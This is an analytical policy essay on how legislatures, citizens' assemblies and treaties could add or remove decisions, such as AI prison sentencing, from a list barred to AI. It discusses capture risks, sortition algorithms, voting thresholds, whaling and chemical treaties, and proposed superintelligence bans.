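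IPPOSI, a group of patient organisations, scientists and companies, convened an Irish jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare, which met from September to December 2024. Its 25 recommendations rested on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Young people in Ireland have since also sat on juries about AI, according to the National Youth Council of Ireland's *Irish Young People Decode AI* (2026). In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar call for a permanent one in the UK. AI companies have also commissioned panels, including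 a four-country poll that Stanford ran with Meta, which Arnesen, Tai and Serban analyse in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*.

The largest recent panel brought together about 150 people, drawn by lot from all 27 EU member states. They met three times over three months to discuss democratic resilience, with AI as one of several topics. They finished on 22 November 2026 and handed 23 recommendations to a vice-president of the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel shows that an assembly could advise on an EU-wide list such as Article 5. But 150 seats average five or six per country, too few to gauge what Greeks or Finns in particular would think. The recommendations also don't bind the Commission.

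In 2019 two English citizens' juries of 18 people each considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it couldn't be both. They put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important for choosing job candidates or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. This suggests that ordinary people can judge each decision on a reserved list separately, and that fewer errors might not persuade them to lift a ban on AI deciding prison sentences.

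### To propose, to veto or to decide

An assembly could hold any of three powers over the reserved list. For the ban on AI prison sentences, they would work like this:

| Power | If only the assembly wants to lift the ban | If only parliament wants to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| To propose | Parliament must vote, and the ban stays | The ban goes |
| To veto | The ban stays | The ban stays |
| To decide | The ban goes | The ban stays |

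Lafont's objections hardly apply to the power to propose changes. She accepts assemblies that challenge majority opinion or raise an issue early, because the public and its representatives still make the decision. The risk is that parliament ignores the proposal, which the Belgian experiment suggests is worse than not asking an assembly for one. A law could require parliament to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's text within, say, six months, and to publish its reasons if it rejects the text.

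An assembly with a veto is another veto player, able only to keep the law as it was. The elected members who voted to lift the ban remain answerable for that vote. In the vote-buying model, an assembly of 100 that votes by simple majority would add 2 to the multiple a vendor must pay, as any other chamber would. But if AI sentencing were fairer and the assembly blocked it, defendants serving unfairly long sentences would have nobody to vote out, because the elected chamber had already voted to lift the ban.

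The objections to citizens' assemblies apply in full when an assembly has the power to decide, and so does the risk that a small sample will misrepresent the public. If 40 people settled the question by simple majority, they would sometimes choose the opposite of what the country's citizens would have chosen after hearing the same evidence. Requiring two-thirds of the assembly to approve removals from the list would reduce that risk for removals, but would also let a minority of members block them. The power to decide is easier to defend for minor entries, such as whether AI may rule on appeals against parking fines, where a mistake would do little harm and another assembly could reverse it the following year.

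## How could a citizens' assembly be captured?

A company that wants influence over a legislature can start years before the vote, by funding campaigns and getting to know the members. It can't do this with a citizens' assembly, because nobody knows who the members will be until the draw, they serve only briefly, and they have no campaigns to fund. Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that this is a better reason to choose people by lot than the usual one, that a random group represents the public.

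Bagg draws partly on history. Ancient Athens used lotteries to make it harder for leaders to promote their followers, and late medieval Italian republics used them to stop factions from manipulating elections. Most historical lotteries drew from a small pool that looked nothing like the population, but they still made it harder for one faction to take over.

Random selection also removes the pressure of a political career, and ordinary people are less likely to share the political class's blind spots. A company selling sentencing software could still offer members cash, but Bagg points out that bribes are easier to police than hints about a future job.

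Even so, he opposes letting randomly chosen citizens write laws. Lawmaking is so open-ended that they would need long training, which would give great power to whoever trained them. He prefers "citizen oversight juries", whose members would have to serve if chosen. Over a few days or weeks, they would hear advocates for both sides and answer a yes-or-no question by a standard fixed in advance. A jury might decide, for example, whether officials who approved a trial of AI sentencing had favoured the vendor at defendants' expense. A jury could also be asked a yes-or-no question about whether to lift the ban on AI prison sentences, but no agreed standard settles the answer, so the people who prepare the members would have more influence.

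### The people who stay

When an assembly dissolves after four weekends, it no longer has members to capture. An AI developer that wanted lasting influence would do better to court the ministry that commissions assemblies, the firm that recruits members, the facilitators and the funders, because they work on one assembly after another.

Whoever commissions the assembly can hold it at a convenient moment or not at all. A law could prevent this by requiring an assembly whenever a government proposes to remove an entry from the reserved list. The same law could fix the wording of the question, so that the assembly answers "May an AI system sentence a person to prison?" rather than "How should courts use AI to reduce delays?", which assumes that courts should use it.

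Witnesses are harder to regulate. The vendor probably knows the most about its software's errors, and Bagg notes that regulators who rely on an industry for information often end up favouring it. Academics could testify instead, but Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, warns that leading universities increasingly depend on AI developers for computing power and research credits. A particular professor may still be quite independent, but organisers should ask about any ties to developers.

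Evidence can change members' minds a great deal. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked 447 citizens, recruited by a text-message lottery, how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Stanger reports that support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 percentage points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Nothing in this account suggests manipulation, but support might have stayed high if the organisers had left out the main trade-off.

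Facilitators can influence the result without saying anything false. They decide who speaks next, which remarks to write down and when to end a discussion. If they file "judges are inconsistent" under problems and "the software can't explain itself" under technical details, the draft will probably favour the software.

An Austrian assembly in 2024 shows what a funder might influence. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn, who thought the government was doing too little about wealth inequality, set up a council of 50 residents to discuss it and give away €25 million. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared the members with volunteers who had not been chosen. Taking part did not increase overall support for taxing wealth and inheritances, which was already very high among volunteers, but it made members much more likely to agree on the details. Afterwards, 87% of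 those surveyed favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, a design the assembly's website had already presented.

The study can't separate the effects of evidence, discussion and framing, and €1 million is a natural place to draw the line. Still, a vendor that paid for an assembly on AI sentencing might get members to settle on "sentences of under a year" just by putting it on the website as an example, without arguing for its software.

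### Bad luck and biased acceptance

Suppose that 40% of the public want to lift the ban on AI prison sentences. If organisers could draw 99 people at random and all of them came, the assembly would have a majority for lifting the ban only about 2% of the time. If 48% of the public wanted to lift it, that would rise to about 35%. Bad luck in the draw therefore matters mainly when the country is nearly evenly split, and then either result would satisfy about half the public.

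However, most people decline. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports that initial response rates to invitations are usually well below 10%. Suppose that of every 1,000 people invited, 400 want to lift the ban and 600 want to keep it. If 8% of those who want to lift it accept, perhaps because they find AI exciting, but only 4% of those who want to keep it do, the volunteers will be 32 supporters of lifting the ban and 24 opponents. Supporters then make up 57% of the volunteers, compared with 40% of the people invited.

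| Public support for lifting the ban | Chance of a majority for lifting it, if both sides accept equally often | Share of volunteers, if supporters accept twice as often | Chance of a majority for lifting it, drawing from those volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Almost nil | 46% | 22% |
| 40% | 2% | 57% | 92% |
| 48% | 35% | 65% | Over 99% |

Biased acceptance is therefore much more dangerous than bad luck. A larger assembly reduces the risk of bad luck but makes the effect of biased acceptance more certain. If 57% of volunteers want to lift the ban, an assembly of 999 drawn from them will almost certainly have a majority for lifting it. These figures don't include the effect of deliberation, which could move opinion in either direction.

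The bias could arise without anyone planning it, and it could just as easily favour the other side if people who fear AI were keener to come. But a developer could encourage a bias in its own favour by advertising the assembly as a chance to shape an exciting technology. This would break no rule about contacting members, since no members would have been chosen yet.

Organisers usually correct for some of this by matching the assembly to the population on traits such as age, sex and education. A small assembly can match only a few traits, so organisers must choose which ones, as The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* notes. Matching corrects the mix of opinions only to the extent that the traits predict them. If 40% of graduates and 40% of everyone else want to lift the ban, and supporters in both groups accept invitations twice as often as other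 people, 57% of the volunteers in each group will be supporters. An assembly with exactly the right proportion of graduates could then still have a majority who want to lift the ban.

Something like this happened in Austria, where the council closely matched the population on 35 categories, including some attitudes. Disslbacher and colleagues measured support for taxing wealth and inheritances on a scale from 0, for neither tax, to 1, for both. The average was 0.76 in a survey of the public and 0.93 among volunteers who weren't chosen, and the members ended up about as favourable as those volunteers. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because only 305 of the 1,374 unchosen volunteers took part in the study. But it is good evidence that an assembly can match the population on many characteristics and still hold different views.

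### Quotas, equal chances and lying

Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal, because people from groups with too few volunteers get better odds. Computer scientists have developed algorithms to manage this conflict between representativeness and equal chances.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that an older algorithm gave volunteers far more unequal chances of selection than it had to. In one real case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The older algorithm gave some of them a chance of at most 0.03%, which effectively excluded them. The paper's algorithm, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. In the same case, it gave everyone a chance of at least 2.6%. Organisers now use Leximin widely, including for the Austrian council.

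Unequal chances of selection give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy, with eight seats for people more concerned about climate change and two for people less concerned, to match the population. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8 in 96 chance of selection, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned joins a group of five competing for two seats, which raises their chance to 40%, and if chosen, they also take a seat meant for someone less concerned.

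An assembly on AI sentencing could use a quota for opinions about the ban to correct any bias that remains after quotas for age and education. But people can misstate their opinions, and organisers can't ask for proof of an opinion as they can for age.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved that Leximin can be very easy to exploit, because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest. In the worst case, one volunteer who reports the right rare combination of traits is certain of a seat, and an organised group can take nearly half the seats for its side. They propose recruiting more volunteers and keeping the highest chance as low as possible. In the climate example, ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions would cut the liar's chance from 40% to about 5%, compared with just under 1% for telling the truth.

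Limiting only the highest chances of selection often leaves many volunteers with no chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) therefore introduces an algorithm called Goldilocks, which penalises both very high and very low chances. In most of the real selections tested, it came close to the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chances.

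Goldilocks also works with a public draw. Organisers publish an anonymised list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and pick one in a live lottery. Volunteers can work out their own chances by counting the panels they are on. This makes it hard for organisers to rig the final draw, but doesn't correct any bias in who volunteered.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, take another approach, which is to make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In principle, one could do this by drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw passed. That would take far too long, but their algorithm gets the same result faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selections. It makes the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which should frustrate anyone hoping to bribe members in advance. It also resists lying about as well as any algorithm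 can, under certain assumptions, though it gives volunteers less equal chances than Leximin does.

When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category, such as age, from the quotas, the panels their algorithm selected were more likely than those selected by Leximin or Goldilocks to match the population in that category anyway. This is encouraging for traits that organisers forget to include. However, if most of the volunteers hold an opinion that nobody measured, no algorithm can correct for it.

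For the reserved list, sincere enthusiasm is probably a bigger problem than lying. If a vendor has 5,000 employees in a country of ten million adults, and organisers send 10,000 invitations at random, about five employees will get one. The company therefore can't pack the pool with its own staff unless people can pass invitations on. But the pool could still include many members of the public who already like its products.

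### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies have run their own exercises to learn what the public wants from AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants could vote on rules or add their own. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the organisers condensed the results into 75 principles and compared them with the company's existing 58.

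Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

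The exercise had little visible effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 doesn't mention the exercise.

OpenAI kept more control over what participants saw. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had chosen. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds, because it depends on how the model interpreted the rules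 and which prompts the company selected.

OpenAI then used internal reviews to decide which changes to make. It adopted some and left out others, including proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

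OpenAI had a reasonable argument for reviewing the proposals. People who judge one answer at a time can't see some risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is also a reason to let them discuss the risks, as members of an assembly would.

Meta went further in that direction with the four-country deliberative poll it ran with Stanford, but the results did not bind the company. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members are appointed rather than drawn by lot, can overrule the company on particular posts. But Stanger notes that Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting or warning the board. In her view, such a board has only the powers the company gives it, for as long as the company allows.

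Abiri objects that being open about rules does not give a company democratic authority to make them. Anthropic explains its choices in detail, but people who dislike them can't vote the company out. Asking more people doesn't solve this. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI and found that 64% feared it would lead to job losses (Anthropic 2026), but the respondents gained no power over what the company did.

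The companies' best reply is that somebody has to decide how a chatbot behaves today, and that consulting the public is better than not consulting it. Anthropic's policy paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) argues that public input makes models more representative, accountable and transparent. OpenAI says no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and admits that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough. It also published its data, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

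This reply seems fair for a chatbot's tone or its default answer to a political question. It doesn't apply to the reserved list, because the power to imprison people belongs to the state and a legislature can already decide who exercises it. A company that surveyed the public about AI sentencing could offer the results to an assembly as evidence, but should not choose the assembly's members or write its question.

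### Which safeguards would help?

The cheapest useful safeguard is to ask members what they think of the ban before they hear any evidence, and compare their answers with a good survey of the public. If 57 of 99 members want to lift the ban but only 40% of the public do, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The organisers could then recruit again, or at least publish the gap. They should also publish how many people accepted the invitation to take part, every document members received, and who pays each witness and facilitator. Disclosure allows opponents to find a bias and the legislature to discount the result, though it won't remove the bias.

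Compulsory service, as in Bagg's juries, would go further and almost eliminate biased acceptance. Many countries already require people to serve on criminal juries, but requiring them to spend several weekends on policy would be less popular. Each exemption, for carers or the self-employed, would also bring back some bias.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced panel of witnesses. Giving a neutral official that job creates one more person to influence. Bagg instead proposes letting each side choose its own advocates, who have an incentive to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence. In an assembly on AI sentencing, the vendor could pick half of the witnesses and a public defenders' association the other half, with equal time and equal public money to prepare. This works less well if there are more than two sides. Victims of crime, for instance, might agree with neither the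 vendor nor the defenders.

A secret ballot keeps a company from paying for individual votes, because the company can't check how anyone voted. Secrecy has much less of a downside here than in a legislature, because assembly members don't stand for re-election, so voters don't need to know how they voted. The result is public, so a company could still promise every member money if the ban was lifted, but it would have to rely on 99 strangers to keep the crime secret.

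Holding several assemblies at once protects against an unlucky draw, but not against one side accepting invitations more often than the other. If 48% of the public want to lift the ban and both sides accept equally often, the chance that at least two out of three assemblies vote to lift it is about 27%, compared with 35% for a single assembly. If 40% want to lift it but supporters accept twice as often as opponents, the chance that at least two vote to lift it is 98%, because all three assemblies draw from the same skewed pool of volunteers.

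Parallel assemblies are more useful for detecting the influence of organisers. Suppose three separate teams each run an assembly, recruiting its members, choosing its witnesses and running its discussions. Two assemblies vote 60 to 39 to keep the ban, and the third votes 60 to 39 to lift it. Luck alone would rarely produce such a gap, although a few persuasive members might. Someone should then examine what the third team did differently.

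Whoever funds an assembly could threaten to withdraw the money. Parliament could give an independent office a fixed budget for several years and forbid it to accept money or free software from AI developers. That office would then become the obvious target for capture, since its staff would remain after each assembly ended. Short terms for its directors, a ban on their working for AI developers soon afterwards, and different facilitators for each assembly would help.

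## Should removing a decision from the list be harder than adding one?

A legislature could let a simple majority ban AI from deciding prison sentences but require two-thirds to lift the ban. Unequal thresholds break May's neutrality condition, which requires a voting rule to treat both options alike, so whoever proposes them needs a reason. The usual reason is that wrongly lifting a ban does more harm than wrongly keeping it.

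### How sure should a legislature be?

Lifting the ban has an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that lifting it is right, B is the benefit if it is right, and L is the loss if it is wrong. The expected gain is larger if p is greater than L/(L + B). If L equals B, the legislature should lift the ban whenever that is more likely right than wrong. If L is twice B, p must exceed two-thirds, and if L is nine times B, p must exceed 90%.

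The same figure applies to adding a ban. If L is nine times B and AI sentencing is still legal, the legislature should ban it unless legislators are at least 90% sure that it is an improvement. The formula therefore supports making bans easy to add and hard to remove, and it counts against requiring a two-thirds majority for both.

Changing the law also has costs, such as retraining staff and cancelling contracts. If B is 1, L is 9 and any change costs 0.5, lifting a ban makes sense when p is above 95%, and adding one makes sense when p is below 85%. Between those values, the legislature should leave the law as it is.

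Nobody can look up L and B, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thinks people have a right to a human judge may put L so high that no evidence could justify lifting the ban, while someone who has spent a year in jail awaiting trial may care more about B. A fixed threshold in the amendment rule settles this disagreement for everyone in advance.

### Why a 90% vote is not a 90% probability

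The share of members who vote for something is not the probability that they are right. So if the formula requires 90% certainty, it does not follow that the voting rule should require the support of 90% of members.

Suppose there is a right answer about AI sentencing, and each of 100 members votes for it 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each vote to lift the ban multiplies the odds that lifting is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote to keep it divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin matters. If the odds start out even, a margin of six votes raises them to about 11 to 1, so a vote of 53 to 47 would be enough for 90% certainty. If members were right only 51% of the time, the same certainty would take a vote of 78 to 22.

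*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) sets out this result, which goes back to Condorcet. On these assumptions, a jury vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence of guilt than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. List adds that the answer also depends on how likely the claim was before the vote. If lifting the ban had only a 10% chance of being right beforehand, members who are right 60% of the time would need to vote 56 to 44.

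Requiring a fixed share of the vote can make a large body worse at finding the truth. If lifting the ban is right and members are right 60% of the time, a group of 12 reaches a two-thirds majority for lifting it about 44% of the time, a group of 100 about 9% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never. List concludes that anyone who wants a special majority as a safeguard against error should require a fixed margin of votes rather than a fixed share. The result can change if members are better at recognising good systems than bad ones, or the reverse. A required share can also serve purposes other than finding the truth, such as giving minorities a veto.

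A vote of 53 to 47 in a real parliament doesn't prove anything with 90% certainty, because the members' votes may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes but doesn't make their votes independent evidence. They may all have read the same misleading report. If all 100 members follow a single trial of the software, and such trials give the wrong answer one time in five, then starting from even odds, p is 80% after a unanimous vote, the same as after the trial alone.

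Legislators' votes count as separate evidence only if members learn about the software from different sources and make different mistakes, which is true of few legislatures. One member might sit in on trials while another studies appeals, and neither could take instructions from a party leader.

It would be better to apply the 90% to each member's own judgment, by asking legislators to vote for removal only if they are at least 90% sure. Criminal juries already work this way, since each juror must decide whether the evidence removes reasonable doubt, not merely whether the defendant is probably guilty. Nobody could check whether legislators complied, but the standard would at least shape the debate. Requiring a two-thirds vote as well would add caution a second time.

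### Which mistake lasts longer?

How bad a mistake is depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose a bad AI system would do as much harm each year as a good one would do good. If the legislature can correct a wrongly kept ban after one year, but needs nine years to notice the harm from a wrongly lifted one and train new judges, then the loss from wrongly lifting a ban (L) is nine times the loss from wrongly keeping one (B).

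People seem to lose skills that they hand over to machines. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too. But these doctors were still doing the work with AI's help, whereas judges replaced by AI would stop sentencing altogether. A country could reduce the risk by having judges keep sentencing a random tenth of defendants, which would lower L and therefore the certainty needed to lift the ban.

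The amendment rule also affects how long mistakes last. If a two-thirds rule keeps a bad ban in force for nine years instead of one, both mistakes last nine years and L equals B. The argument for demanding 90% certainty then fails, because it depends on a wrongly kept ban being easy to correct.

A ban also harms people who are hard to identify. If accurate AI sentencing would spare 10,000 defendants a year an average of one month in prison each, the ban adds about 830 years of imprisonment annually. None of those defendants would know that the ban had harmed them, whereas a man wrongly sent to prison by a machine would be on the evening news. Drug regulators have the same problem, since patients harmed by an approved drug are much easier to identify than patients who died waiting for one. Legislators may therefore be too cautious about removing bans even without a special threshold.

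It seems right to make removing prison sentences from the list harder than adding them, because courts would be slow to rebuild lost skills and nobody can give a prisoner back lost years. The same rule is harder to justify for parking fines, which a city can refund.

### Bans that protect a profession

If adding entries is easy, people will propose some to protect their own jobs. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or treating clients, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The state's association of social workers supported the law. Chatbots have given dangerous advice to people in distress, so there were good reasons for it. But it also protects therapists from a cheap competitor, and some of the people it affects can't afford a therapist.

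Mixed motives don't make a ban wrong. Judges might oppose AI sentencing because they fear for their jobs and still be right. A ban is more suspicious if its supporters can't point to any harm, or if it lets members of the profession use the same AI and charge for its decisions as their own.

A higher threshold for removing decisions makes it hard to undo a ban that a profession has won to keep AI out of its work. If adding a decision takes 51 votes out of 100 and removing one takes 67, the profession has to win only once, perhaps in a year when AI is unpopular, and its opponents then need a two-to-one majority to lift the ban. Rappaport and McGinnis's principle of symmetry is meant to prevent this. A legislature could keep adding easy and still follow that principle by making narrowly passed bans expire after a few years.

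### Three international lists

Governments have kept lists of forbidden things by treaty for decades. Three of them show what high thresholds do over time.

| List | Votes needed to add or remove | Who may propose | Has anything come off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, on trade in endangered species | Two-thirds | Any member state | Yes |
| Moratorium on commercial whaling | Three-quarters | Any member state | No |
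| Stockholm Convention, on toxic chemicals | Consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | Any member state | No chemical, but some exemptions have closed |

None of them requires more votes for removing than for adding.

The CITES treaty bans most commercial trade in the species listed in its Appendix I and requires permits for trade in those listed in Appendix II. Under the *CITES Convention* (1973), a state must submit a proposal to change either list at least 150 days before a meeting, and two-thirds of the states present and voting must support it. In 2010 Monaco proposed adding Atlantic bluefin tuna to Appendix I. Japan, which bought most of the catch, lobbied against the proposal. It lost by 68 votes to 20, so it would also have failed under a simple majority.

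In 2022, members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, moved the short-tailed albatross from Appendix I to the less strict Appendix II. Under the treaty's guidelines, a species on Appendix I can't leave the list altogether until it has spent at least two intervals between meetings on Appendix II, usually about six years, while members monitor the effects of trade. Removing a species therefore takes longer than adding one, but it doesn't take more votes. A list of decisions forbidden to AI could copy this. Before sentencing came off the list entirely, for example, AI could be allowed to set short sentences for defendants who agree to it.

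The International Whaling Commission began in 1946 as a whalers' club of 14 countries, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). It takes most decisions by simple majority, but changing the rules on hunting requires three-quarters of the members voting (treaty text, US Statutes at Large). EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* reports that in 1982 members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from 1986. The ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. An influx of new members made such measures possible, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*.

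The decision included a promise to review the ban by 1990 and consider new catch limits, but no provision for the ban to lapse, and it is still in force. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban no longer necessary (*Another close call whaling moratorium*), but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. To reach the same share by recruiting new members, the whaling side would have needed 63 of them. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to end the ban lost by 41 to 27, according to the campaign group Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*.

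Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to buy votes on whaling, including those of landlocked countries. Japan's deputy commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, replied that India, which opposed whaling, got 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it (Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002)). This is a weak defence, because India has thousands of times as many people. Developing countries that voted with Japan tended to get more Japanese aid, but Britain, France and the United States seem to have cut aid to countries that joined the whaling side. In 2010 reporters from London's Sunday Times posed as agents of a billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and filmed officials from six countries negotiating for bribes (Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010)).

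The three-quarters rule protected the ban from a bare majority that aid may have helped to create. It has also made the ban very hard to reconsider, even for whale populations that have recovered. Governments first justified the ban mainly by the shortage of whales, but many now oppose whaling on principle. A ban on AI sentencing that began as a response to errors could similarly remain after the errors were fixed.

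Countries that wanted to keep whaling found other ways. Norway lodged a formal objection, which exempts it, and Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a reservation. Japan hunted under scientific research permits until it left the commission in 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group. A company has no such right to opt out of a national law, though it could move its business to a country without the ban.

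The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, bans or restricts chemicals that persist for years and build up in living things. An expert committee screens each proposal, writes a risk profile (Centre for Science and Environment's *How does the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) review chemicals?*) and then makes a recommendation. The member states decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a three-quarters majority of those voting (Stockholm Convention's *Amendments*). In 2015, the other members outvoted India, which opposed listing the wood preservative pentachlorophenol.

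This division of labour suits a reserved list. Experts could estimate p, the probability that AI sentencing is an improvement, and elected members could decide how bad each mistake would be.

Industries that can't keep a chemical off the list can ask governments for exemptions. These normally expire after five years unless the member states extend them, and once no country uses an exemption, nobody can register for it again. For PFOS, a chemical once common in stain repellents, this rule has ended the exemptions for carpets, leather, textiles, paper and several other products, according to the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024). The treaty still allows DDT for controlling the mosquitoes that spread malaria, because a complete ban could have caused many deaths. A narrow exemption like this can help people whom a ban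 would harm without lifting it for everyone else.

### Who would certify that superintelligence is safe?

A law could name the conditions for lifting a ban instead of setting a voting threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. Signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted 134,015 signatures. The ban would cover building AI rather than leaving decisions to it, but a reserved list with conditions for removal would raise the same problem of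 who decides that they are met.

The statement doesn't say who would decide. In a debate published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, compared the idea to drug approval, with independent experts who have no money at stake judging the developer's evidence. That procedure is sensible, but a regulator's approval isn't a broad scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, build consensus in the way the UN's climate panel does. Many researchers who attend NeurIPS work for AI developers, so it would be awkward for the conference to judge whether those developers may proceed.

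In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty to put such a ban into effect. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and agreement among scientists that its methods work. A council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so in practice those two governments would probably decide whether scientists agreed.

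Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, objects to banning superintelligence until someone proves it safe, because he thinks nobody can find out whether it is safe without building at least large parts of it. Only an officially approved group could then do the research, and Ball fears the power of such a monopoly. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Ball as saying that a statement against ever building it would have bothered him less. This surprised the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, because the safety condition had looked to him like a concession to people like Ball.

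Public buy-in is easier to measure but no easier to define. In the institute's own US poll, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A later poll might show support for going ahead, but someone would have to decide how much support is "strong" and whether Americans' support is enough when the rest of the world would share the risk. Buy-in helps to show that the public accepts the risk, but scientific consensus is better evidence of how large the risk is.

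International law offers few models for deciding when to lift a ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke also points out that accurate conditions tend to be hard to verify. For example, the right condition for lifting the ban on AI prison sentences is that AI sentencing is fairer than human sentencing, but people might never agree on whether it had been met. It would be easy to check whether the software agrees with appeal judges in 95% of cases, but a vendor could train its software to pass that test without making it fairer.

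### Expiry dates, forced votes and trials

A legislature can be careful about removing a ban without requiring a large majority. It could let the ban expire unless a majority renews it, so its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. Finke recommends that an international limit on AI training end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The drawback is that everyone knows the date, so lobbyists can save their money for the renewal vote, and developers who expect to win it can prepare in advance.

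A legislature that bans AI from setting prison sentences could require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban early but only a simple majority to renew it every eight years. A budget crisis in the third year would then be unlikely to end the ban, but members could let it lapse after seeing eight years of evidence. If L is very large, it may be better to make the permission expire instead, as with the Stockholm exemptions. AI sentencing would then stop unless a majority voted to continue it.

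Sometimes a proposed change never gets a vote. In *Submajority Rules*, Vermeule (2005) defends rules that let a minority force a majority to act in public. For example, one-fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can demand a recorded vote. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices can take up a case, although five can still dismiss it later (*Interpreting Government Practices*, 2025). If a quarter of a legislature could force a recorded vote on any entry once per term, a committee chair could no longer protect an obsolete ban by keeping it off the agenda, and the majority would still decide whether to remove it.

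The same device could protect a ban. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* discusses a proposed change to the US Constitution under which a quarter of either house could make a new federal regulation subject to a vote in Congress. With a similar rule in the EU, 180 of the 720 members of Parliament, rather than the 361 who must object now, could stop the Commission from removing a use from Annex III until a majority had approved the removal.

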